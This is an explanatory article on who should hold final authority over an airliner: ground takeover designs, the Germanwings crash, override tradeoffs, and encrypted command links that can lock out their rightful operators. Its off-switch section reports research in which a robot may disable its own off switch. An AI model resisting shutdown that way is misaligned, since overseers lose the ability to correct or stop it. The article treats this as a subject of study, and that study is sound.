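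Driscoll and colleagues list aircraft systems that a hostile person could misuse, and misuse of each one has contributed to a catastrophe. The person could dump fuel, or pump it between tanks until the aircraft was out of balance. They could run the trim to its limit or lower the landing gear at high speed. If they switched off the heating for the pitot probes, ice could block them, as it did on Air France 447. The list also includes de-icing, spoilers, thrust reversers, brakes, electrical power distribution and radio tuning.

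Earlier studies of ground control mostly considered three places to connect to the aircraft. The flight management system plans the route, the autopilot holds altitude, heading and speed, and the flight and engine controls move the aircraft. Connecting to the flight management system works over a slow radio link but gives ground controllers little power over someone at the controls. Connecting directly to the flight controls gives them more power but requires a link with very little delay. Neither approach protects the fuel valves or the pitot heating.

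Driscoll and colleagues sketch two ways to wire a system that would lock out everyone on board. In the first, which they call the "Porcupine", separate wires run from central override boxes to every control that the system has to intercept. The boxes might not have enough surface area for all the connections. If four boxes each needed a line to each of 200 controls, the aircraft would need 800 lines.

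In the second design, "Remote Agents", a highly dependable network connects the boxes to small units inside each aircraft system, and these units intercept the controls locally. If the 200 controls belonged to 15 systems, four boxes would need only 60 network connections. But the units would still have to intercept the same 200 controls, and the network would add another component that must not fail. Driscoll and colleagues consider both designs expensive and highly disruptive to existing aircraft, and think any alternative would be too.

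Circuit breakers are the biggest obstacle. An airliner has many, and designers would have to replace each with a fail-operational group of four. Four override boxes could each operate one breaker in the group. With a three-channel network, the units would need an extra voting stage to turn three commands into four. Driscoll and colleagues expect the breakers alone to make retrofitting an existing airliner prohibitively expensive.

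Boeing's patent solves a much smaller part of the problem. It protects the autopilot's power supply, but a hijacker might still be able to switch off something else the autopilot needs. Driscoll and colleagues, who are engineers at Honeywell, call the obstacles to controlling an aircraft from the ground against a hostile or suicidal pilot "probably insurmountable", even before considering whether ground staff deserve more trust than pilots. Honeywell sells avionics and could profit from a workable system, which makes its engineers' pessimism somewhat more credible.

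Soft Walls would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Flight International reported that fly-by-wire aircraft would need only software changes. But on the Boeing 777, the designers would have to remove the guarded switch that gives pilots direct control or make Soft Walls work despite it. Removing the switch would take away the pilots' protection against faults in the normal software.

### No known installation

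There is no public evidence that any airline has flown passengers with an uninterruptible autopilot or Soft Walls. Flight International described Boeing's system as a proposal when the company received the patent. A patent owner does not have to build the invention or show that it is safe enough to fly.

Soft Walls also faced practical obstacles. Most airliners in 2003 had mechanical controls. Lee thought his team could build the system into ordinary autopilots, but nobody knew how long that would take or what it would cost. He expected certifying the software to be the main expense even on fly-by-wire aircraft. The closest system in regular service is probably Auto GCAS, which the pilot can override.

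Some people, including the historian Norman Davies, have suggested that an uninterruptible autopilot was responsible for the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, a Boeing 777 that vanished in March 2014 with 239 people on board. Boeing would have had to install the system secretly, and nobody has produced a part, a maintenance record or a certification document to show that it did. A simple system might have been easier to hide, but one thorough enough to stop a determined crew would have needed hardware throughout the aircraft, where mechanics would probably have noticed it.

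Nobody has established why the aircraft disappeared. Driscoll and colleagues mention that a pilot may have crashed it deliberately, and cite the flight as one of the losses that led people to call for a way to control airliners from the ground.

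## Who should have final authority

Final authority belongs to whoever's command prevails when two commands conflict. On a piloted aircraft, the law gives it to a person on board. In the United States, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and must explain this in writing only if the regulator asks. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also gives an airline captain authority "without limitation" over the other crew members.

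### The disconnect button

The design rules for airliners give pilots the physical means to use this authority. eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires a quick disconnect for the autopilot on both control wheels and another for the automatic throttle on the thrust levers, so pilots can reach them without letting go of the controls. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disconnect on command.

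A startled pilot may pull on the controls without pressing the button. If the autopilot responded by trimming the other way, it could leave the aircraft badly out of trim. The rule therefore prohibits an autopilot from creating a hazard when the crew apply force against it. According to *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006), in the trade publication AIN, the American regulator added autopilot override, speed protection and cockpit annunciations to its standards that year, bringing them closer to European practice.

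The rule covers the autopilot and automatic throttle but not the flight control computers beneath them, so an Airbus pilot who presses the disconnect button still has envelope protection. It also relies on the pilot starting to correct the flight path within a reasonable time after a malfunction. An autopilot mode that nobody on board can disengage, such as the one Boeing patented, would not comply with the current rule.

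The law assumes that the person with final authority can reach the controls. On one flight in 2015, he could not.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf was cruising at 38,000 feet with 150 people aboard. The captain left the cockpit, and half a minute later the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft descended on autopilot for ten minutes and hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone aboard. It had no fault that could have contributed to the crash. The BEA's *Final Report* (2016) concludes that the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, planned the crash and caused it deliberately.

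The captain could not get back into the cockpit because its door was designed to keep hijackers out. After September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could resist small-arms fire and forced entry. An American team of aircraft designers, airlines and crew had judged that a stronger door's safety risks were small compared with the risk of another attack.

On this A320, a person outside the cockpit typed a code to sound a buzzer, and a pilot inside unlocked the door with a switch. In case the pilots had collapsed, an emergency code sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds. But a pilot could cancel the request by moving the switch to LOCK, which also disabled the keypad for five minutes. He could repeat this as often as he liked, so the pilot inside always had the final say over whether the door opened.

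The cockpit recorder picked up one buzz, several calls on the interphone, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. Under the American rules, a captain locked out like this would still have had final authority over the flight, but in practice the co-pilot had it because of the door switch.

In March 2012, three years before the Germanwings crash, a locked cockpit door helped protect a JetBlue flight from its captain. Soon after the A320 left New York for Las Vegas, the captain became incoherent, turned off radios and told the first officer they were not going to Las Vegas. When the captain went to the lavatory, the first officer brought an off-duty captain into the cockpit. The captain returned and tried to enter his code, but passengers held him down, and the first officer landed in Texas. A door that always opened for the captain would have helped on the Germanwings flight, but it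 would have let the JetBlue captain back to the controls.

The BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". It considered fingerprint readers, a key that a pilot could take with him, and moving the armoured door back to give the pilots a lavatory on their side. If the door were moved, neither pilot would have to leave the secure area and nobody would have to decide whom to let back in, but passengers would lose a lavatory and one pilot could still attack the other. The BEA found that every option either weakened security or added cost with little or no security benefit. It considered attacks from outside the cockpit a greater threat than a repeat of this crash, so it recommended no change to the door.

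European regulators recommended keeping at least two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA thought this would make pilot suicide harder but not impossible. In 1994, the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight deliberately flew it into the ground, and the co-pilot beside him failed to stop him.

### The case for taking over from the ground

Three weeks after the Germanwings crash, Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, the head of German air traffic control, called for technology that would let ground staff take over an airliner in an emergency and land it. According to Bloomberg (2015), he said drones already flew this way, but he did not expect a system for airliners before the next decade. He also wanted a thorough study of the pros and cons first.

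Pilots' unions were sceptical of remote control. According to *German air controllers urge remote control of planes after crash* (Huebner and Bryan, 2015), the German union warned that people could abuse it and argued that only the pilots in the cockpit have all the information. The British union worried about creating a new vulnerability.

The Germanwings timeline supports the German union's point about information. Controllers made their first unanswered call to the aircraft nearly three minutes after the descent began, a little over seven minutes before the crash. A crew dealing with a sudden loss of cabin pressure may also dive without answering the radio. *Pontifications*, a Leeham News commentary against remote control, asks how a pilot on the ground could tell such cases apart in eight to ten minutes, and whom the aircraft should follow if that pilot was wrong.

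The A320 was transmitting its selected altitude, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. A setting of 100 feet over the Alps would have been much stronger evidence than silence. But the co-pilot had also selected 100 feet several times on the flight to Barcelona that morning, during a descent that controllers had ordered, and that flight landed normally. A ground controller who took over then would have stopped him about two hours before the crash, but for the first few seconds the data would have looked the same if a pilot had merely turned the knob too far.

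### Why one design cannot defeat both rogues

Driscoll and colleagues, who were considering single-pilot airliners, argue that no design can protect against both a suicidal pilot and a hostile person at the ground station. If ground staff can take over from the pilot, a hostile person at the station can do the same, even when the pilot is healthy.

If the pilot and the ground controller send conflicting commands, and each claims that the other has gone rogue, the aircraft receives the same messages whichever one is telling the truth. It therefore has to respond the same way in both cases, and in one of them the response will be wrong.

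| Design | Rogue pilot, sound controller | Sound pilot, rogue controller |
|---|---|---|
| The ground prevails | Aircraft saved | Aircraft lost |
| The pilot prevails | Aircraft lost | Aircraft saved |

Letting the pilot prevail in some situations and the ground in others does not avoid the choice, because someone or something then has to decide which situation the aircraft is in. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that whoever makes this decision is the ultimate authority. The designers choose that authority when they design the system, and it stays fixed for the life of the design. In *Cyber Safety & Security for Reduced Crew Operations*, his slides for the same project, Driscoll labels the two cases "mutually exclusive".

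Driscoll and colleagues also doubt that ground staff deserve more trust than pilots. Unlike a rogue pilot, a rogue controller would not have to die in the crash and could crash more than one aircraft. The override could also fail by accident. They object that it would give attacks and faults a new route to every critical system on an aircraft that had been safe without it.

Driscoll and colleagues allow no exceptions to the mutual exclusion, but it applies only to guarantees. If other evidence distinguishes the two cases, a design that uses it may respond correctly most of the time in both. Whatever weighs that evidence will still have final authority, and it will sometimes be wrong.

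### Shared keys, more stations and automatic detection

Splitting the key among several people, who must all approve a takeover, can reduce the risk of a rogue controller. If the pilot is one of them, he has a veto, which a suicidal pilot will use. If they are all on the ground, a rogue controller can't take over alone, but the group can still overrule a healthy pilot.

Requiring several ground stations to agree has a similar effect. But as with redundant flight computers, a common cause could defeat them all at once. For example, someone could feed every station the same false information. Driscoll and colleagues therefore require redundant ground crews to be totally independent, with separate communication channels to the aircraft.

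With two pilots, the aircraft could do better by following any two of the captain, the co-pilot and the ground. The captain and the ground could have outvoted the co-pilot on Germanwings 9525, and the co-pilot and the ground could have outvoted the captain on the JetBlue flight. Two sound pilots could also outvote a rogue controller, so this design handles both cases in the table.

Two-of-three voting fails when two of the voters are wrong or under duress. The Germanwings captain would have needed a way to vote from the cabin, and a hijacker could force a captain to use it. Two hijackers with both pilots' credentials would have a majority. An airliner with a single pilot has only two voters, so its designers must decide in advance which one prevails when they disagree.

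Software could try to detect a rogue or incapacitated pilot by itself. It would have no motive to crash the aircraft, and it could react faster than a controller. But its decision would be final, and an attacker could target the software or its sensors. Driscoll and colleagues think an airliner with one pilot would very probably need a way to take over if the pilot became incapacitated. They argue that this system would have to withstand some of the actions a hostile pilot might take, because an incapacitated pilot might still be working the controls.

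Each of these measures can make a wrong decision less likely. Driscoll also suggests that ground control might be acceptable sooner on cargo flights or restricted routes, where presumably fewer people would be at risk. But a designer still has to choose who or what has final authority, which depends on how often each candidate is likely to be wrong.

### When an override is worth keeping

Let *a* be the chance per flight that the automation makes an error that would destroy the aircraft. Let *c* be the chance that a person with an override corrects the error in time. Let *m* be the chance per flight that someone uses the override to wreck an aircraft that the automation would have landed safely. That someone may be a hijacker, a suicidal pilot or an honest pilot who is mistaken. If all the losses are equally bad, the override is worth keeping when

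*a* × *c* > *m*

Suppose a person corrects half of the automation's errors, and a harmful override occurs once in 100 million flights.

| Automation's error rate per flight | Errors in a billion flights | Errors a person corrects | Flights lost to an override | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 50 | 10 | Keep the override |
| 1 in 50 million | 20 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
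| 1 in a billion | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | Remove it |

The override saves a net 40 aircraft at the highest error rate but loses a net nine or ten at the lowest, even though the people using it perform no worse.

The target of one failure in a billion hours applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, so an autonomous aircraft could meet it and still belong in the top row. If an aircraft has 100 such kinds of failure and each only just meets the target, a catastrophic failure will occur about once in ten million hours, which is the error rate in the top row if each flight lasts one hour.

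People may also become less likely to correct errors as the automation improves, because the errors that remain are rare and confusing, and people who seldom intervene get out of practice. If a person could correct only one error in ten, the override would make no difference even at the highest error rate in the table.

The rule also applies separately to each person who might hold the override. A pilot in the cockpit and a controller on the ground differ in how likely they are to correct an error and how likely they are to cause harm, so a designer could reasonably give an override to only one of them.

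### Why the rates are hard to measure

The best evidence on harmful overrides concerns pilots who crash on purpose. The BEA searched its own database and that of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization for events since 1980. It found 12 accidents and incidents in which a crew member deliberately endangered the flight, may have done so, or had a mental disorder that affected its safety. Five were crashes of passenger flights, which killed 422 people. Adding Germanwings 9525 brings the number of such crashes to six. If airlines averaged 20 million flights a year over those 35 years, which is a rough guess, there was about one such crash per 120 million flights.

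That is close to the figure in the example but very uncertain. Investigators could not determine why the EgyptAir co-pilot acted as he did in 1999, or find a technical explanation for the SilkAir crash in 1997. The list omits Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which remains unexplained. It also omits honest mistakes, which count as harmful overrides if the automation would have completed the flight.

Records of illness in flight are poor too. Driscoll and colleagues estimate from British figures that about 0.25% of pilots become incapacitated in a year. The BEA warns that the available data do not give an accurate picture, especially of mental illness, because people are reluctant to report it, authorities do not always investigate, and court proceedings and medical confidentiality restrict what information can be shared. Two weeks before the Germanwings crash, a doctor had recommended psychiatric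 hospital treatment for the co-pilot, but nobody told the airline or the authorities.

The automation's error rate is hard to measure because a good system produces so few errors. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 50 million, the break-even point in the table, an operator would need about 150 million flights without an error. At nearly 13 million flights a year, that would take more than 11 years of all US flights. The manufacturer would also have to leave the software unchanged throughout, since an update can introduce a new fault, as may have happened with the A320 in 2025.

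A ground override on airliners has no operating record. Its misuse would also not occur at a steady rate, as component failures do, because attackers would have more reason to break into ground stations once the stations could control airliners. Designers can compare rough ranges for these rates, but an argument that depends on a difference of a factor of two or three is weak.

### When there are only seconds

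Even a pilot who usually makes the right decision may make it too late. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) challenge the common principle that a human must have final authority over automation. They argue that whether this principle is correct depends on the context, and use probability theory to support machine-initiated trading of authority, in which the machine can take control without waiting for a person to hand it over.

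Whether a pilot or a computer makes better decisions in an emergency can depend on how much time there is. In an invented example, the computer is right in 95% of emergencies, however little time it has. The pilot is right 99% of the time with ten seconds to think, but only 40% of the time with two.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions with ten seconds | Wrong decisions with two seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
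| Always the pilot | 1 | 60 | 61 |
| Always the computer | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The pilot with ten seconds, the computer with two | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Dividing final authority between the pilot and the computer according to the time available to decide works best. Always giving it to the computer works almost as well, but always giving it to the pilot works much worse because most pilot errors come from lack of time.

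In this arrangement, the computer has to judge how many seconds remain, because a person cannot do that in time. If the pilot cannot cancel the takeover, the computer has ultimate authority throughout the flight, even if it seldom uses it. In that case, the arrangement is consistent with the claim by Driscoll and colleagues that ultimate authority must be the same in every situation, although the two seem to conflict.

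An F-16 pilot can cancel an Auto GCAS recovery and so keeps final authority. This suits an air force that trusts its pilots and mainly worries that they will pass out or lose track of the ground. It would not have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot. The ground-proximity warning sounded for the last 25 seconds of that flight, and he could have cancelled any automatic pull-up. To protect passengers from a pilot like him, the computer would need final authority, and the passengers would then depend on it never being wrong about the terrain.

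### The off-switch game

Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied the related question of when a machine has reason to let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot tries to do what the human wants but is not sure what that is. It can switch itself off, bypass the human and act at once (for example, by disabling its off switch), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

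Suppose a good action is worth 10 points, a bad one −20, and switching off 0. If the robot is 70% sure its action is good, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average, because the human allows a good action and stops a bad one.

If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20, or 5.7 points, still much better than acting at once. This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good.

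| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human errs 10% of the time | Human error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 5.7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | Any error at all |

This is the earlier rule for keeping an override, but it also accounts for how much is at stake. Waiting for the human is worthwhile when the harm the human prevents by stopping bad actions outweighs the benefit lost by stopping good ones.

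According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is very unsure of what the human wants has a strong incentive to defer but becomes too inefficient to be useful. For example, an autopilot that asked for approval before every turn would save the pilot little work.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a robot that estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough. The paper warns against learning systems that ignore uncertainty, because they may disable their own off switches.

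An aircraft's estimate of its own uncertainty also has to be accurate. On Qantas Flight 72, the flight control computers acted on false angle-of-attack data as if it were correct. A robot in the off-switch game that was equally sure of a false reading would expect to gain nothing by waiting for the pilot.

The game also assumes that switching off is harmless, which is false if doing so leaves nobody flying the aircraft. An aircraft's off switch is useful only if it hands control to someone or something that can fly it, such as a pilot, a ground station or a simpler backup controller.

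Finally, the human in the game makes mistakes but means well. A hijacker would deliberately stop good actions and allow bad ones. In the game's terms, his error rate would be close to 100%, so a machine should not defer to him however uncertain it is. An aircraft therefore needs a way to check who sent a command from the ground before deferring to it.

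## Encrypted command links that shut out the rightful operator

The check that keeps impostors off a command link can also lock out the rightful operator, even when the radio works and the command is sensible.

Leaving out the check is risky because people send false instructions to aircraft. Driscoll and colleagues count 18 "phantom controllers", people who posed as air traffic controllers over the radio, in Britain in 1999. They also describe an Air France flight from Japan whose captain radioed that an electrical fault had disabled half of his cockpit avionics. Someone then sent the crew false air traffic instructions and tried six times to steer the aircraft into danger. The captain believed his message had made the flight a target, and suggested that encrypting it might have prevented the attack.

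### Secrecy and authentication

Encrypting the captain's message would have kept the attacker from learning that the crew was struggling. Authentication would have exposed the instructions as false, whatever the attacker knew. A link can have encryption or authentication without the other. For example, a command can be readable by everyone and still carry proof of who sent it.

Encryption alone does not verify who sent a command. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Bulk Security Standard for Spacecraft Communication* (2026) explains that a decryption routine turns any input of the right length, even radio noise, into some output. A receiver that acted on the output without a further check might carry out a meaningless command.

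Authentication usually matters more than secrecy for a command link, because an impostor who can make an aircraft climb can do more harm than an eavesdropper who learns that it is about to climb. Separating authentication from secrecy may also help with the law, because almost every country restricts encryption in some way, and some of those laws apply specifically to secrecy. But Driscoll and colleagues point out that the keys have to stay secret even if operators use them only for authentication. Operators can therefore face the same laws if they send the keys over an encrypted channel instead of delivering them by a physically secure route.

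### One command from the ground to the aircraft

The Goddard standard covers spacecraft, but an unmanned aircraft could use the same steps. The ground station and the vehicle share a secret key. Before sending a command, the station gives it a number, encrypts it, and calculates a message authentication code from the key, the number and the encrypted command. The code is 128 bits long, so a forger's guess has about one chance in 340 trillion trillion trillion of being right. Changing the command or its number would require a different code, which nobody can calculate without the key.

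Each command carries a number that protects against replay. An attacker could record a genuine "descend" command and transmit it again an hour later, and its authentication code would still be correct. The aircraft therefore stores the number of the last command it accepted and rejects any command whose number is not higher.

When a message arrives, the vehicle first corrects any radio errors it can. It checks that the number is high enough, then calculates the code itself and compares it with the one in the message. If they match, it decrypts the command, acts on it and stores the new number. If they differ, it deletes the message and leaves the stored number alone. If a forged message could change the stored number, an attacker could send one with an enormous number, and the vehicle would then reject everything the real operator sent.

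Under the standard, the vehicle also reports whether a command failed because of radio errors or authentication, but this requires a working link back to the ground. The Raytheon patent by Langston describes a two-way link as preferable for taking over an airliner but also allows a one-way link, over which the operator would get no report. An aircraft that silently rejects every command looks much like one with a broken receiver, so these lockouts are also hard for outsiders to count.

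### When the ground counter falls behind

Suppose an aircraft last accepted command number 10,450. The ground station's computer then fails, and engineers restore it from a backup in which the last number used was 10,000. The next command, number 10,001, has the correct key and code, but the aircraft rejects it as a replay. It will reject every command until number 10,451. If the operator sends a command every ten seconds, the lockout lasts 75 minutes, during which an airliner would cover more than 1,100 kilometres.

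An operator who knows the cause can end the lockout immediately by moving the counter forward, for example to 20,000. This uses up almost none of the available numbers. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center calculates that a spacecraft receiving a million bits of commands per second for ten years would use about 600 billion numbers, and its 64-bit counter has 18 billion billion.

The cause is hard to find. The standard suggests that a spacecraft might report its stored number about once a week, but an aircraft would have to include it in every status report for the operator to find the fault in time. Even then, the operator could mistake the mismatch for an intrusion because, according to ESA, rising sequence numbers can also help to detect unauthorized messages. An aircraft that has accepted 450 more commands than the ground station has a record of sending looks the same as one that has been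 obeying an intruder with a stolen key.

Waiting for the counter to catch up is also risky, because the aircraft will execute whichever command carries the number 10,451. An operator who has been trying one order after another may get a manoeuvre that no longer makes sense.

The station has also used 450 numbers twice. This encryption method uses the key and the number to generate a string of bits, which the computer combines with the command. Two commands with the same key and number get the same string, so an eavesdropper who has recorded both can cancel out the string and learn how the commands differ. The eavesdropper can also learn enough from repeated numbers to forge authentication codes. After such a failure, the engineers should change the key as well as the counter.

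As a precaution, the standard has the station save its counter at intervals of 100 or more. After a power failure, the station restarts at the saved number plus the interval. If it had last saved 10,400, it would restart at 10,500, ahead of the aircraft's counter. But this does not help if the station is restored from an old backup. A station restored to 10,000 would restart at 10,100 and still be locked out.

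### Too far ahead

Some receivers also reject a number that is too high. The open-source program *spacedls 0.4.0*, documented on Docs.rs, reports one error when a number is equal to or behind the last one, and another when it is beyond a set window. The window limits how far a single mistaken message can push the stored number forward.

With a window of 1,000, the aircraft in the example would accept any number from 10,451 to 11,450. An operator who set the counter to 20,000 to end the lockout would still be locked out, and might wrongly conclude that the counter was not the problem.

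A window can also cause a lockout when nothing has broken. Suppose a ground station sends automatic messages several times a second, and the aircraft misses 1,200 of them while it is behind a mountain. When the signal returns, the next message's number is 1,201 ahead of the last one accepted, which is outside the window, so the aircraft rejects it. Each new attempt raises the number further, so this lockout will never correct itself, unlike one caused by a counter that has fallen behind.

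The designer can make the window larger than any plausible gap, or have the station stop counting when it receives no reply. The station could restore contact by going back to a number inside the window, but it would be reusing numbers that an eavesdropper may have recorded.

### Clocks, keys and hardware

A station can avoid storing a counter by basing its numbers on the time. For example, the Goddard standard allows the station to multiply the number of seconds since a fixed date by 128, which leaves room for 128 commands each second. Several control centres can then command the same vehicle without telling each other which numbers they have used.

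But the clocks then have to be right. If a backup station with a clock one hour slow takes over, its numbers are 460,800 too low, and the aircraft may reject its commands for up to an hour. A fast clock does more damage because correcting it causes the problem. If a station's clock is a day fast, an aircraft with no window may accept a command from it. Once engineers correct the clock, the aircraft will reject every command for the next 24 hours and will probably run out of fuel in that time. The quickest way to regain control would be to set the clock a day fast again.

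Some systems identify the sender with a certificate, a signed electronic document that ties a key to a person or organisation until a set date. If the certificate expires during a flight, the aircraft may start rejecting the rightful operator's commands. If the aircraft's clock has reset to a past date, the aircraft may reject a new certificate as not yet valid.

A lost or mismatched key causes a similar lockout, and changing the number will not fix it. If the decryption hardware on the aircraft has failed, a new key will not help either. These faults can look alike from the ground, but they need different repairs.

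| Cause | Does a higher number help? | What restores the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ground counter has fallen behind | Yes | Moving the counter past the last accepted number |
| Ground counter is beyond the window | No, it makes the gap larger | A new key, with the counters starting again |
| Ground clock is slow | Yes | Correcting the clock |
| Key is lost or does not match | No | Another key that both ends already hold |
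| Certificate has expired | No | A new certificate, or a grace period set before the flight |
| Decryption hardware has failed | No | A second unit, or a way around the first |

A new key can fix the second fault only if the aircraft still accepts the command to switch keys. An aircraft that applies the same window to that command will reject it too, so the designers have to provide for the switch in advance.

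### Whose keys a chartered aircraft carries

Even when the equipment works, people have to agree on which keys to use. Driscoll and colleagues imagine an airliner whose cryptographic equipment comes from an avionics supplier. The manufacturer sells the aircraft to a leasing company, which leases it to an airline. When the airline does not need the aircraft, it rents it to a charter company, which hires a crew that normally works for a rival airline. The keys could belong to any of these companies or to the crew, who might load them before the flight.

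If the charter company's ground station uses one set of keys and the aircraft still carries the airline's, the aircraft will correctly reject every command from the people now responsible for it. The engine maker may also want its own key, so that it can receive performance data from engines it leases by the hour. Driscoll and colleagues criticise proposals that treat a standard public key infrastructure, which issues and revokes certificates, as a complete answer. The infrastructure can distribute keys, but the companies still have to decide whom to trust with them.

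Many countries require that some part of the government be able to read encrypted messages, and the easiest way to allow this is to give it the keys. An airline might trust the American government not to pass the airline's keys to North Korea but be less sure that it wouldn't pass them to Israel or Britain. A government that holds a key to the command link could also use it to send commands, unless the airline uses separate keys for encryption and authentication and shares only the encryption key.

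An aircraft may have to change keys when it enters another country. If the two ends of the link do not switch at the same time, the result is what Driscoll and colleagues call a "dead zone", in which encrypted communication is impossible. The aircraft could accept both the old and the new key for a few minutes on either side of the border, but a stolen key would then work for longer. A handover between two ground stations in the same country can cause the counter failure described above if the second station does not have the last number the first one used.

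### The delay that encryption adds

Changing keys also takes time because common encryption programs must convert each new key into internal data before using it. Their designers often make this step slow on purpose, so that an attacker who tries billions of keys must repeat it billions of times. The delay is a poor tradeoff for an aircraft that has a short message to send at a border.

Encryption adds a small delay to every message. A common method works on blocks of 128 bits, so the computer may have to wait for a whole block before it can start, and the message may also carry another 64 bits of security data. On a slow link of 2,400 bits per second, those 192 bits take 0.08 seconds to send. A pilot on the ground must receive data from the aircraft before responding, so the delay for the round trip is 0.16 seconds. Encrypted acknowledgements would double that to 0.32 seconds, not counting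 the time the computers need for calculations.

Driscoll and colleagues put the total communication delay for unmanned aircraft at up to a couple of seconds, so encryption may be a small part of it. The delay hardly matters for an order to fly to a new altitude, but it matters much more when a person is moving the elevators by radio and may correct an error the aircraft has already corrected. Variation in the delay can be worse than the delay itself, because control software can allow for a known lag but not an unpredictable one.

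Unmanned aircraft can reduce the problem with links of around 10 billion bits per second and special encryption hardware, but Driscoll and colleagues doubt that airliners could get so much radio capacity. Honeywell designed BeepBeep, an algorithm published in 2002 that encrypts and authenticates in a single pass and changes keys quickly. Driscoll and colleagues are promoting their own company's algorithm, but the weaknesses they describe in general-purpose encryption do not depend on whether BeepBeep is the best answer.

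### Lockout and Unlock in COP-1

Spacecraft engineers have a standard procedure for one kind of lockout. It comes from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common radio protocols. The committee's *Communications Operation Procedure-1* (COP-1, 2003) delivers commands in order and without gaps. Ground software numbers each command and resends any that go missing, while software on the spacecraft checks the numbers and reports back.

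These numbers are separate from the security counter. They restart at 0 after 255, so they could not prevent replays for long. Suppose the next number due is 50, and the spacecraft's designers have set a window from 40 to 59.

| Number received | Response of the spacecraft |
|---|---|
| 50 | Accepts the command and expects 51 next |
| 51 to 59 | Discards the command and asks the ground to resend from 50 |
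| 40 to 49 | Discards the command as a duplicate |
| Anything else | Enters lockout |

A number far outside the window may mean that the two ends are out of sync or that a stranger is transmitting. In lockout, the spacecraft rejects all commands sent through the numbered service until it receives an Unlock directive. CCSDS's *TC Space Data Link Protocol* (2015) defines this directive and a second, Set V(R), which gives the spacecraft the next number to expect but has no effect until Unlock has arrived. Both directives bypass the number check, as does an expedited service for urgent commands.

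COP-1 therefore lets an operator recover from a numbering error without a key, but by itself it does not check who sent the Unlock directive. *Finalizing the CCSDS Space-Data Link Layer Security Protocol*, by Fischer, Aguilar-Sanchez and colleagues, explains that space agencies specified a companion, the Space Data Link Security Protocol, because protecting these links had become more important for civilian missions too. The companion protocol adds authentication, encryption and the longer counter that prevents replays.

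Using both sequence numbers and security numbers can cause a lockout that neither would cause alone. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center gives an example in which the ground sends ten ordinary commands and then an urgent one, numbered 1 to 11 for security. The sixth command gets lost. COP-1 discards commands 7 to 10 because they are out of order, but the urgent command bypasses that check, and the spacecraft stores its security number, 11. When the ground resends commands 6 to 10 with their original security numbers, the spacecraft rejects them all as replays.

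The remedy is to assign the security number just before transmission. The resent commands then carry the numbers 12 to 16, and the spacecraft accepts them. No key or clock needs repair, because the two steps were correct and only their order was wrong.

In the Goddard arrangement, a message reaches COP-1 only after passing authentication. The Unlock directive therefore cannot end a lockout caused by a bad key, because the spacecraft would reject it too. CCSDS's *Review Documents* (2018) describes, in draft, extended procedures for the security protocol that cover key management and the records of which key and settings each connection uses. These procedures help an operator change keys before a problem occurs, but they too need a link that the spacecraft can still authenticate.

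### Message signing on small drones

Many small drones exchange messages with their ground stations in a format called MAVLink. MAVLink 2 offers optional signing, which authenticates messages but does not encrypt them. The drone and the station share a 32-byte key. The sender adds 13 bytes to each message: one to identify the link, six for the time and six for a signature calculated from the key, the message and the time.

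The six-byte signature is much shorter than Goddard's 16-byte code, but it still has about 281 trillion possible values. An attacker sending 1,000 guesses a second would need nearly 9,000 years to send that many.

Instead of a counter, each message carries a timestamp measured in ten-microsecond steps since the start of 2015. The drone rejects a message unless its timestamp is later than that of the previous message from the same sender on the same link. It accepts a new sender's first message only if the timestamp is no more than a minute behind the drone's own time.

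A small drone may have no clock that runs while it is switched off, so it saves the time and resumes from that value when it is switched on. It moves its time forward when it gets a later time from GPS or from a correctly signed message. A station whose clock is a year fast can push the drone's time a year ahead, and the drone will then reject a second station whose clock is correct. Stations follow the same rule, so the second station can get accepted once it receives a signed message from the drone and moves its own time forward to match. This would not happen on a link that carries messages only to the drone.

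If the owner loses the key, they cannot retrieve it from the drone by radio. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot program, accepts unsigned messages through the drone's USB port, so the owner can plug in a computer and set a new key. A thief could do the same, but only after taking the drone. The port is out of reach during a flight, but many small drones also have a separate hand controller that does not use MAVLink, and its pilot may still be able to land the drone.

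### Obeying the wrong test

The opposite failure destroyed a Global Hawk, a large American unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, in 1999. The aircraft obeyed a flight termination signal meant for another test. Such a signal makes an aircraft crash deliberately before it can endanger people outside the test area.

Designers have good reason to make a termination receiver easy to trigger. If a runaway aircraft is heading for a town and the receiver rejects the signal because of an expired certificate, people could die, whereas a false termination over an empty range destroys only the aircraft. Designers therefore favour availability over integrity, and the 1999 crash shows the risk of that choice.

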